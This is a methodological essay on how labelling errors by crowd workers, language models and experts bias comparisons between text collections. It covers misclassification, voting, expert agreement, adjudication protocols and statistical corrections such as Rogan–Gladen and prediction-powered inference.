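If a predicate is true of 20% of texts, a 5-point gap in sensitivity creates a false difference of 1 point, while a 5-point gap in specificity creates one of 4 points. If the predicate is true of only 1% of texts, the same gap in specificity creates a false difference of almost 5 points, several times the true share. Such a gap in specificity could arise if a glossary tells judges that "bars" means Xanax and one of the forums is mostly about nights out.

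Epidemiologists call this differential misclassification, and it can arise even when no judge is careless. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* describes a case where a risk factor doubles the chance of an illness. If a database records 90% of drug use among people with the risk factor but only 50% among everyone else, a drug with no effect appears to raise the risk of the illness by 10%.

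A small difference in sensitivity between groups may bias a finding only slightly. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated vaccine studies in which sensitivity was 97.5% in one group and 92.5% in the other. The estimated odds ratio was typically 9% too high when sensitivity was greater among vaccinated people and 4% too low when it was greater among unvaccinated people. Errors of that size would not hide the benefit of a vaccine that works well, but they could matter for a finding that depends on a difference of a few points.

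Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a comparison much like D5's, in which software reads 10,000 patients' notes for mentions of an adverse event. The true effect of a new antibiotic was 1.0 on the log-odds scale used in logistic regression. With an annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random, the estimate was 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate, but one missed more events among patients on the new drug and the other missed more among the comparison patients. Their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the true effect than the less accurate annotator's estimate.

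They also found that the choice of labeller made a large difference in real data. In a trial of a literacy programme, human graders' scores for children's essays had given an effect of 0.44. Scores from eight language models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, and the model whose scores correlated best with the graders' did not give the effect closest to 0.44. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reversed the original finding about when the news credits or blames officials. The original labels came from crowd workers, so the reversal shows that the finding depends on who does the labelling, but it does not show which labels are right.

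### Counting undecided answers

D5 counts "confusing/cannot be decided" as two scores of 0.5, which can also create a false difference between collections. Suppose a predicate is true of 10% of the texts in each of two collections, A and B. All the workers choose "confusing/cannot be decided" for 40% of A's texts, which therefore score 0.5 each, and label everything else correctly. A's average is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.26, while B's is 0.10, so A appears 16 percentage points higher.

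A score of 0.5 is five times the true share here. It would be neutral on average only if the predicate were true of half the undecided texts. Even if only one of the three workers gives up on each of those texts, A comes out 8 points higher under D5's double weighting.

Other ways of counting give very different results from the same answers:

| How undecided texts count | Share in A | Share in B | Observed V |
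|---|---|---|---|
| As 0.5 | 26% | 10% | 0.16 |
| As "no" | 6% | 10% | −0.04 |
| Left out | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| As "yes" | 46% | 10% | 0.36 |

Leaving out the undecided texts gives the right answer here only because the example assumes that the predicate is true of them as often as of the rest. That is unlikely if workers give up because they don't recognise a drug's name, since the texts they give up on probably mention drugs more often than the others do.

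Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured the effect of missing answers in a different task. They asked language models to infer the race of about 20,000 North Carolina voters from their names, and compared the answers with the race the voters had reported. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave no usable label for about half of the voters, and it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly as a result, the gap in average age between White and Black voters appeared 6.0 years larger than the true gap of 4.3 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error caused by missing answers, but not the error caused by wrong ones.

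A report should therefore list undecided answers separately. In the example, it would state that workers marked 6% of A's texts "yes", 54% "no" and 40% undecided, compared with 10% "yes" and 90% "no" in B. Readers could then see that V might lie anywhere between −0.04 and 0.36, and that an expert should next read some of A's undecided texts.

### Why more workers may not help

Majority voting removes mistakes that few workers make, but it makes matters worse when most workers make the same mistake. It therefore improves sensitivity only when a typical worker is more likely than not to recognise a true case. Suppose each worker has a 40% chance of recognising a true case, independently of the others. A majority of three then catches 35% of the true cases, and a majority of nine catches 27%. If each worker's chance were 60%, the same panels would catch 65% and 73%.

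Voting does reduce false alarms. If each worker's specificity is 0.95, a majority of three has a specificity of about 0.99. For workers with a sensitivity of 0.4, this gain roughly offsets the sensitivity lost by voting, so V shrinks to about 35% of its true value with either one worker or three, and to 27% with nine.

Averaging workers' scores avoids the extra loss from voting but keeps the original bias. If 40% of workers recognise a true case and answer "yes", its average score settles near 0.4, rather than 1, as the panel grows.

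In practice, workers' chance of labelling a text correctly varies with its wording. The pilot in the earlier example had 60 true cases with familiar drug names and 40 with obscure ones. The next table shows the effect of majority voting on these cases if workers answer independently.

| Workers per text | Familiar names caught | Obscure names caught | All true cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 62% |
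| 3 | 97% | 10% | 62% |
| 9 | Over 99% | 2% | 61% |

Having nine workers vote costs nine times as much as using one and catches about the same share of true cases. The vote also almost always misses obscure names that a single worker would miss only occasionally. If those names are concentrated in one collection, voting widens the gap in sensitivity between collections, which creates false differences.

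The majority's answers would still look reliable, because a second panel of nine would reach the same verdict on nearly every text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that labelling errors can bias results even when accuracy and agreement between raters are high.

More sophisticated methods estimate each judge's reliability from the pattern of their answers. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents one that needs at least three imperfect labels per item and allows the judges to differ in accuracy. Such methods can help when judges make different mistakes. But if every judge misses the same slang term, their answers look the same for a text that uses it as for a text that mentions no drug. Telling these texts apart requires someone who knows the term or a source that explains it.

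### Why a small p-value may not help

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no true difference and only chance were at work. Collecting more texts reduces the influence of chance but does not remove a consistent labelling error. EFSA's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* states that systematic errors would remain "even in an infinitely large study".

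With accurate labels, a test at the 5% level would wrongly report that forum A is higher about 5% of the time. The judges' labels create a false 10-point difference between the forums, so the test makes this error about 60% of the time with 100 texts from each forum and 85% of the time with 200. With 1,000 texts from each, a typical p-value would be about one in a billion. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which D5 uses to limit false findings, does not correct this error because it uses the same p-values.

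Errors that are equally common in both collections are less dangerous. In simple cases, they make real differences harder to detect without making false alarms more frequent, as *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* explains. But they can still increase the proportion of reported findings that are false.

Suppose a team tests 100 findings, of which 80 are false and 20 are real differences, each present in 30% of the texts in one collection and 10% in the other. With perfect labels and 47 texts per collection, the team would detect about 16 real findings and wrongly accept about 4 false ones, so one in five accepted findings would be false. If the labels had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, it would detect only 8 or 9 real findings and still accept about 4 false ones, so nearly a third of accepted findings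 would be false.

Similar effects can arise when lay people understand a professional term differently from researchers. For *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, Millner, Lee and Nock (2015) asked more than 1,500 people online whether they had ever attempted suicide, then asked for details. Of those who said yes, 11.3% described something that did not meet researchers' definition, such as preparing to act and then stopping. In simulated studies, this level of error made real effects harder to detect. It could also produce false effects if the people who misclassified themselves differed from the others on what the study measured. Offering more answer options roughly halved the errors.

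In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues estimated how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 language models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the new labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The error rate approached 70% for results with p-values near 0.05, so these results need the most checking.

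Newer models may make fewer mistakes than these, which are at least a year old, but accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in risk. Tasks on which human annotators agreed more closely were no safer.

### How errors spread through a system

D5's filter can reproduce lay judges' mistakes because it was trained on crowd workers' ratings. If 40% of workers recognise an obscure drug name and the rest answer "certainly no", the prediction that best fits their ratings of a text using that name is about 0.4. More ratings from similar workers would make the filter better at predicting 0.4. A current language model may already label 4-AcO-DMT correctly as a psychedelic, so training it on lay ratings could make its labels worse.

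The filter then applies what it has learned to far more texts than people could read. The collections in D5's problems average about 17,000 texts, and the filter works on half of each, or about 8,500 per collection. If a predicate is true of about 20% of those texts, a difference of roughly 2 points between the collections is enough to pass D5's p-value cutoff of 0.001. The filter creates a false 2-point difference if its sensitivity is 10 points higher on one collection than on the other. It can therefore keep false findings as well as discard true ones.

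Errors can also affect which findings a system proposes. In a small experiment, Zhong and colleagues trained Flan-T5 to propose descriptions that the same model had rated as valid. After training, the model's estimate of its proposals' validity rose from 0.22 to 0.37, but crowd workers' estimate rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. The crowd workers' ratings therefore did not reflect most of the improvement that the model measured. For technical predicates, the crowd's estimate would be unreliable too, so it would take experts to tell whether the training had helped.

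If a check leaves out technical predicates, as D5's did, the system's measured validity applies only to its easier findings. Suppose a system produces 70 everyday findings and 30 technical ones. A check that covers only the everyday findings confirms 42 of them, so the measured success rate is 60%. The rate for all 100 could be between 42% and 72%, depending on how many of the technical findings are true.

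Leaving out hard cases can also make one system look better than another. In Pipal and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, while pyethnicity, an older tool that labelled everyone, was correct for 78.5%. On the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was correct for 90.0%, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from skipping the harder names. Comparisons between discovery systems also need to account for skipped cases. If one system produces mostly everyday findings and the other mostly technical ones, a check limited to everyday findings covers most of the first system's output and little of the second's. Each success rate should therefore appear beside the number of findings the check left out.

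## Choosing experts and dealing with their disagreements

The technical findings that D5 left out of its check still need an expert. Before hiring one, a team must decide which speciality it needs, what proof of it to accept, how many people will judge each text and what they will see. It must also decide whether experts may decline to answer and who settles their disagreements.

### Speciality and proof

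A sensible choice of expert is someone who makes the same judgement at work. A pharmacist can say whether blurred vision is an anticholinergic effect, while a drug researcher may know more about recent street names. Some projects need an expert only to help write the rules. O'Connor and colleagues, for example, took advice from a toxicologist but left the labelling to trained annotators.

A broad requirement such as "a medical degree" can let in people with the wrong training. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 92 people through Prolific to check samples from its collection of 469,000 claims about figures in scientific papers. Those checking medical claims needed a graduate or doctoral degree in medicine, nursing or health sciences. One example task was to decide whether two CT scans taken eight months apart supported the claim that a patient's disease was stable.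 Radiologists make that comparison routinely, but many people with a nursing or health sciences degree have never learned how.

The paper calls these people "verified domain experts". The screening it describes consists of Prolific's filter for degrees, residence in the United States and long experience on the platform. Such filters usually rely on participants' own reports. Even a truthful answer shows only that someone once completed a course, not that they have practised since or know the topic.

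When real experts are rare, even a few false claims of expertise can matter a great deal. Suppose 2% of a platform's members hold a medical degree and 1% of the others falsely claim one. The false claimants make up 0.98% of all members, so about a third of the people who pass the filter have no medical degree. Higher pay for medical tasks would give people more reason to claim a degree they don't have.

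In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested candidates before hiring any. They advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and received 117 proposals in four weeks. They gave 19 candidates a sample task about a treatment for acid reflux, which tested medical knowledge, attention to instructions and the quality of written explanations. They shortlisted seven for interviews and hired five.

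Unlike a degree, a sample task measures the skill the project needs. But a candidate working at home can ask a chatbot for the answers, so a live interview is a useful second test. If the project needs a licensed doctor, the organisers can also check the public register that many countries keep. This requires the candidate's real name, which crowd platforms often hide.

Ansari and colleagues paid an average of $14 an hour, not much more than D5's crowd workers earned, while Joseph and colleagues paid $22 to $35.

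A team can keep testing its experts during the work. For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each judged 200 answers to exam questions, including 15 control items. The team measured how well the experts agreed on the control items and removed one expert as an outlier. Checking agreement can catch an expert who is guessing, but it can also lead a team to remove the only one who knows a recent guideline. Control items with well-established answers reduce that risk, because the team can score experts against those answers instead of against each other.

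### How many experts, and what they see

Having one expert judge each text is cheapest, but it can't show how much the answers depend on the choice of expert. Using two experts reveals disagreements, and a third can settle them. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two experts will disagree on 18% of the texts. If a third reads only those texts and casts the deciding vote, about 97% of the final labels will be right. Having three experts read everything and vote would give the same accuracy but take 38% more reading. Real experts share some mistakes, for instance because they learned the same outdated definition, so the gain will usually be smaller.

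Experts should see the whole text and the definition of the predicate, but not the system's answer, each other's answers or which collection the text came from. Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that seeing an answer can influence experts, though the evidence is mixed. Two experts judged each of 200 claims without seeing the collection's label, and they agreed on 65.4% of the medical claims and 79.6% of the general science claims. Other experts then saw the labels and accepted 84.9% of the medical ones and 79.2% of the general science ones.

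The two sets of percentages measure different things, since agreement between two people reflects both people's mistakes. If experts judged medical claims correctly 78% of the time and erred independently, two of them would agree on about 65%. They accepted 84.9% of the labels, which is more than expected from the blind test. The researchers attribute the rise to the easier task, but some experts may also have deferred to the label. The general science results show no such rise, since the same calculation puts blind accuracy at about 88%, higher than the rate at which experts accepted the labels.

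Letting experts decline to answer keeps guesses out of the labels. The form should distinguish "the text doesn't give enough information" from "I don't know this subject", because another expert can help only in the second case. Ansari and colleagues offered a single option, "I cannot verify this specific example", which covers both.

### Five clinicians and ten abstracts

Joseph and colleagues studied how well experts could do the job that automated fact-checkers attempt. They took claims from Reddit posts about health conditions, such as that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems in people with cystic fibrosis. Software retrieved ten abstracts of randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance, for each claim.

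Five clinical experts read the post and the ten abstracts. They judged whether each abstract matched the claim's population, intervention (such as a drug or food) and outcome, and whether it was relevant overall. They then chose one of six labels for what the abstracts showed together. Five of the labels ranged from "refutes" to "supports", with "inconclusive" in the middle, and the sixth was "no relevant abstracts". The experts explained their choice in about 100 words, and could also give a separate verdict based on their own clinical knowledge.

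Each expert judged 20 claims over three rounds, taking about 20 minutes per claim. The whole study cost $1,432, or about $14 for each of the 100 verdicts. After the first ten claims, the researchers clarified the labels, but agreement on the next five was still low. For the last five, they filtered out claims that they thought no trial could test, improved the search, and listed each claim's population, intervention and outcome. They also spent four hours in meetings with the experts. These are the results for the last five claims:

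| What the experts judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether an abstract's intervention matched the claim | 0.714 |
| Whether its population matched | 0.416 |
| Whether its outcome matched | 0.200 |
| Whether it was relevant overall | 0.155 |
| What the ten abstracts showed together | 0.124 |
| The claim, in their own clinical opinion | −0.184 |

The experts agreed most on the question closest to "what does this text mention?", the kind of question D5's validity measure depends on. They agreed much less about what the evidence meant, so the low agreement values are a poor guide to how well experts would agree on whether a post mentions a drug.

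The kappa of 0.124 also makes the experts look more divided than they were. They answered "no relevant abstracts" in 20 of the 25 verdicts, and all of them gave that answer for three of the five claims. If the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a common version for more than two judges, these figures imply that two experts picked at random would have given the same verdict 70% of the time, compared with 66% expected by chance.

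The negative value for clinical opinion means that the experts agreed less often than chance would predict. With only five claims, this could easily have happened by accident. The labels also included "no expert opinion", for experts who lacked knowledge of the field, so the calculation may have counted abstentions as disagreements. Joseph and colleagues warn against generalising from these numbers.

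They give three reasons why the task was so difficult.

The first is missing evidence. One person asked whether grapefruit interferes with two epilepsy drugs, but no trial had tested this. Some trials would be unethical because the exposure is harmful, while others would be impractical or of no use to doctors. The search may also have missed relevant trials, since the experts saw only what the software had retrieved. In a small test of the search method, abstracts scored an average of 1.7 for overall relevance, where 1 meant irrelevant and 2 somewhat relevant. Missing evidence made claims impossible to verify, but the experts often agreed that nothing relevant had been retrieved.

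The experts disagreed about underspecified claims. For example, someone with ADHD wrote that herbs are "proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean reducing menstrual symptoms, and others took it to mean skipping menstruation. The writer wanted their ADHD medication to work throughout the month. The experts thought the writer was mistaken that the cycle affected the medication, but they disagreed about whether this mistaken premise should count against the claim about herbs.

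The experts also applied different standards of truth. If pineapple juice does help with sinus problems, but more slowly than someone claims, one expert might call the claim a minor inaccuracy and another a serious falsehood that could lead people to neglect better treatment. Experts often accepted each other's explanations but still chose different labels. Asking separately whether a claim is accurate and how much harm it could do might remove some of these disagreements, though the study did not test that.

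### Why kappa can be low when experts mostly agree

Kappa depends on the base rate as well as on how often judges agree. In each row of the next table, two experts read 100 texts and agree on 90 of them. They disagree on the other ten, and each expert answers "yes" to five of those.

| Both "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | When one says "yes", the other agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
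| 45 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 15 | 75 | 90% | 68% | 0.69 | 75% |
| 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 50% |
| 0 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0% |

When nearly every text is a "no", two experts will agree on most of them even if they never agree on a "yes". Chance agreement is then so high that ten disagreements are enough to reduce kappa to zero.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. On the first of three levels of question, they agreed on 83.3% of answers in one set of records, with a kappa of 0.69. In a second set, they agreed on 75.0%, but kappa was only 0.34. The paper attributes the lower kappa to the high share of "False" answers in the second set, which was 72.5%.

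That explains only part of the drop. If chance agreement had been the same in both sets, the 75.0% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.54. The fall from 0.69 to 0.54 reflects less agreement between the experts. Some of that fall may be luck, because the second set had only 40 questions at this level.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports the same effect among physicians who marked answers written by several language models. The physicians often agreed on the answers from two small models, which were mostly wrong, but their kappa for these models was lower.

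A high percentage of agreement can also overstate how consistent experts are. Ansari and colleagues describe their experts' 65.4% agreement on medical claims as substantial. If the experts chose "supported" and "refuted" about equally often and rarely declined to answer, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance alone, and kappa would be about 0.31.

Low kappa at a low base rate is still a warning if the finding depends on the rare "yes" answers. In the third row of the table, when one expert says that a text mentions a side effect, the other agrees only half the time. A report should therefore give the four counts for each pair of experts: both "yes", both "no", and the two ways of disagreeing. Readers can calculate any measure of agreement from these counts and see whether the experts disagree about many texts or only about the few that the finding depends on.

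### How often physicians agree about medical AI

A much larger body of physicians' judgements comes from HealthBench, a test of medical AI that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers to 5,000 health conversations. A language model grades the answers against these criteria, and OpenAI collected physicians' own judgements to check its grading.

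*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 items. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of items, which makes kappa roughly 0.36. Most disagreements were ties, because 94.1% of items had only two physicians' judgements.

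Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few outliers would have barely improved agreement.

The criterion accounted for another 15.8% of the variation, and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to individual cases. Their model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, so the 81.8% includes differences between good and bad answers on which physicians agreed. It should therefore not be read as a measure of disagreement.

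Missing information was one of the clearest sources of disagreement. A separate group of physicians had marked some conversations as ambiguously worded or lacking context, and others as uncertain because medicine has no clear answer.

| Type of conversation | Items on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

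The type of conversation still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even with more context. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, so the second row doesn't show that they agree about contested medicine. Two physicians who would choose different treatments may still agree that an answer acknowledges the uncertainty.

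Physicians also disagreed slightly more when criteria used more evaluative language, which fits the advice to ask about concrete signs where possible. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit from having physicians judge cases in their own speciality, but they had to infer each physician's speciality from the cases assigned to them, so they could have missed a real benefit.

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' professional questions, each with its own criteria written by physicians (*InclusionMed*, 2026). According to OpenMFM's slide review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician wrote the conversation and the criteria, another reviewed them independently, and a final stage resolved ambiguities. This process should produce clearer questions. But the review gives no rate of agreement, and a rate measured on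 the finished cases would not show how often the physicians had disagreed during preparation.

A large number of expert reviews does not make up for a missing agreement rate. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) states that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, but not how often two physicians agreed about the same response.

Agreement also varies with the material. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians' scores agreed 77% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 88% on another, from a hospital emergency department. A team therefore needs to measure its experts' agreement on its own texts rather than rely on a figure from another study.

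### A protocol for settling disagreements

The following procedure suits a check in which experts decide whether a predicate is true of each text:

1. Two experts judge every text separately, without seeing the system's answer or the source collection. About one text in twenty appears twice, at least a few days apart.
2. For each "yes" and each difficult "no", the expert quotes the words that decided the answer and gives a one-sentence reason.
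3. The team saves these labels and calculates agreement before the experts talk to each other.
4. The experts discuss the texts on which they disagree. They may change their answers but don't have to reach agreement.
5. A third expert, who did not help to build the system, judges each text still in dispute. This expert reads the other two experts' reasons only after giving an independent answer, then decides the label or marks the text as unresolved.
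6. The team publishes every expert's original labels beside the final ones, along with the reasons and the number of unresolved texts.

Discussion can correct simple oversights, such as a missed sentence. It can also lead a less confident expert to give way to a more senior one, so agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how clear the texts were. Saving the original labels lets readers see how much the discussion changed them.

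The third expert should also record why the first two disagreed. In the main set of myeloma records, experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 answers (65.2%). Of the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39.2% were equivalent answers in different words, 36.4% had no clinical importance, and 8.4% were clinically significant. Without these categories, a reader might conclude that the experts had disagreed about something important in about a third of answers.

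In the second set of myeloma records, the team excluded 11% of the question-and-record pairs after adjudication. Such exclusions can bias a comparison, as can undecided answers from crowd workers, so studies should report the number of excluded items separately for each collection.

An adjudicated label can still be wrong. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel re-scored 30 cases that expert panels had already scored. The second panel's scores matched the original scores less closely than a group of language models' scores did. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a different panel might have set different reference labels.

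Publishing each expert's labels also lets readers test whether the disagreements affect the finding. Suppose one expert marks 24% of collection A and 12% of collection B as true, while a stricter expert marks 16% and 5%. They disagree on many texts, but V is 0.12 for one and 0.11 for the other, so the finding hardly depends on who is right. If the stricter expert had marked 16% and 14%, that expert's V would be only 0.02, and the team would need to settle the disagreement before reporting a difference.

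### A bad question or a divided field

Experts' written reasons often show that they were answering different questions. In Joseph and colleagues' second round, a person with lupus wrote that their doctor wanted to prescribe prednisone, a steroid, to reduce their kidney inflammation. Given the same ten abstracts, one expert concluded that they supported the claim, another that they partly refuted it, and another that none of them was relevant.

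The expert who found nothing relevant pointed out that every group in the trials had received prednisone, so the trials could not show what it did by itself. The expert who found support had considered prednisone combined with another drug, cyclophosphamide. The question "Does adding prednisone reduce kidney inflammation, compared with the same treatment without it?" would have left less room for these two readings. The team should then test the new wording on new texts, as in a pilot.

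Having the same expert read some texts twice helps to identify another cause of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on breast biopsies in which pathologists' agreement fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline abnormality. In a related study, pathologists who looked at such a biopsy again repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Much of the disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from cases so close to the boundary that the same person decides differently on different days. More readings per case can help, since averaging reduces this inconsistency.

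When the field is really split, experts understand the question in the same way, cite the same facts and give the same answers on a second reading, but still disagree with each other. The split may also follow their training. For example, addiction specialists might label patients' accounts of rising opioid doses as addiction, while pain specialists label the same accounts as undertreated pain.

If experts disagree because they use two different definitions, a majority vote would depend on how many experts the team had hired who use each one. Adding more experts would make the result look more certain without resolving the dispute. The team should write down both definitions, have the texts labelled under each, and report two values of V. If the difference between the collections appears under only one definition, the team should name that definition in the finding.

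## Combining a few expert judgements with many cheaper ones

Experts can rarely read a whole collection, even to apply a single definition. At half a minute per text, one expert would need about 280 hours to read both collections in an average D5 problem. Most teams can get only a few hundred expert labels, and must use them to draw conclusions about thousands of texts that only crowd workers or a language model have read.

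### Correcting a rate with known error rates

If a pilot has measured the judges' sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), a team can rearrange the equation for the observed share to recover the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the earlier example, judges with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 reported 21.5% for collection A. The formula gives (0.215 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.165 / 0.55, or 30%. It also corrects the 10.5% reported for collection B to 10%, so V rises from 0.11 to its true value of 0.20.

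Dividing to undo the shrinkage also magnifies any error in the inputs. A pilot with 50 true cases could only narrow the judges' sensitivity to between 0.46 and 0.74, so the corrected rate for A could be anywhere from 24% to 40%, before allowing for uncertainty about specificity.

Specificity matters most when the predicate is rare. If these judges marked 3% of texts as true, the corrected rate would be −3.6%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem when checking whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative corrected rates with zero. Its specificity was 91 out of 94, so any observed rate below 3.2% becomes zero, though the true rate may be higher.

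A larger pilot reduces these problems only if its texts are similar to those in the real check. In the earlier example of two drug forums, 20% of the texts in each forum satisfied the predicate, but judges caught 90% of these in forum A and only 40% in forum B. The table shows the effect of the correction at different error rates.

| Error rates used | Share in A | Share in B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
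| No correction | 22% | 12% | 0.10 |
| A's rates for both | 20% | 8% | 0.12 |
| B's rates for both | 49% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Each forum's own rates | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Borrowed error rates make the false difference larger, and they do most damage when they come from the forum that is harder to judge.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect in real data. Two language models graded biology answers from two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the graders' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both answering models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Using separate error rates for each model no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the 95% intervals were about 100 points wide or more.

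The graders could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. For one grader, Se + Sp − 1 was only 0.09, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 with a confidence interval for each group in a comparison, and making a weaker claim if it is low or differs between groups.

Even with suitable error rates, a corrected difference may be too uncertain to report. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two sides of a comparison separately and accounted for uncertainty in the error rates when calculating the interval for the corrected difference. The interval included zero, so the paper did not claim a difference.

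### Adding the experts' average correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random subset of the texts, and the team calculates

estimated rate = mean of the cheap labels + mean of (expert label − cheap label) on the expert-checked texts

with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Suppose a crowd labels 1,000 texts and marks 21.5% as true. An expert reads a separate random 100, which the crowd has also labelled. The expert marks 31 of them as true, and the crowd marked 22, having missed 12 true cases and raised 3 false alarms. The average correction is 9 percentage points, so the estimate is 30.5%.

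The method, known as PPI, makes no assumption about why the cheap labels are wrong. If experts label a random subset from each forum, each forum gets its own correction, and on average the false difference between forums disappears. Survey statisticians have long used the same estimator, which they call the "difference estimator", to combine a small sample with cheaper information about the whole population.

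How much the cheap labels help depends on how often they differ from the experts'. In this example, where the true rate is 30%, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

0.169 / 1,000 + 0.148 / 100 ≈ 0.00165

The first number is the variance of the cheap labels and the second is the variance of the corrections. With the 100 expert labels alone, the variance would be 0.21 / 100, or 0.0021, which is 1.28 times the variance with both kinds of label. Adding the cheap labels to the 100 expert labels therefore gives about the same precision as 128 expert labels alone.

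*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas that allow the same calculation for other methods. The table shows how many expert labels alone would give the same precision as the expert and cheap labels combined.

| Quality of the 1,000 cheap labels | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se 0.6, Sp 0.95 | 52 | 128 | 152 |
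| Se 0.9, Sp 0.98 | 266 | 328 | 366 |

With the poorer labels, a team would get a worse estimate by using its 100 expert labels for a Rogan–Gladen correction than by ignoring the crowd and averaging the expert labels. The correction uses the expert labels only to measure the crowd's errors, although they also provide direct evidence about the true rate. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples of this kind.

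The last column shows *PPI++* (2023), a later version of PPI that weights the cheap labels. A weight of 0 means using only the expert labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight here is about 0.62 for the poorer labels and 0.83 for the better ones.

Adding more poor labels hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of them, ordinary PPI would make the 100 expert labels only as informative as about 142, compared with 480 for the better labels. Poor labels can make the estimate less precise when the predicate is less common. In collection B, where the true rate is 10%, ordinary PPI with the poorer labels makes 100 expert labels as informative as about 95, while PPI++ makes them as informative as 136.

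A finding that compares A with B needs expert labels from both. With 100 expert labels and 1,000 of the poorer crowd labels from each, PPI++ would estimate V at 0.20 with a margin of error of about 9 points. The expert labels alone would give a margin of 11 points, so adding 2,000 crowd labels reduces it by only two points.

The texts that experts label have to be chosen at random. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that if a text's chance of getting an expert label depends on what the label would be, every method they tested gives a biased answer, including averaging the expert labels. They also warn against using the same expert labels to train the filter and to measure the correction. If a team uses the same 100 labels for both, the filter will look more accurate than it is on other texts, and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

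In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that clearly identified Gemma 3 as the more accurate model. But it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. When the cheap labels are that poor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the expert labels, so an unlucky sample of them may make it misleading.

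### Estimating judges' reliability without experts

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each judge is from the judges' answers alone. It needs several judges per text and works in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each text's label.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and calculate the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that the predicate is true of each text.
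4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

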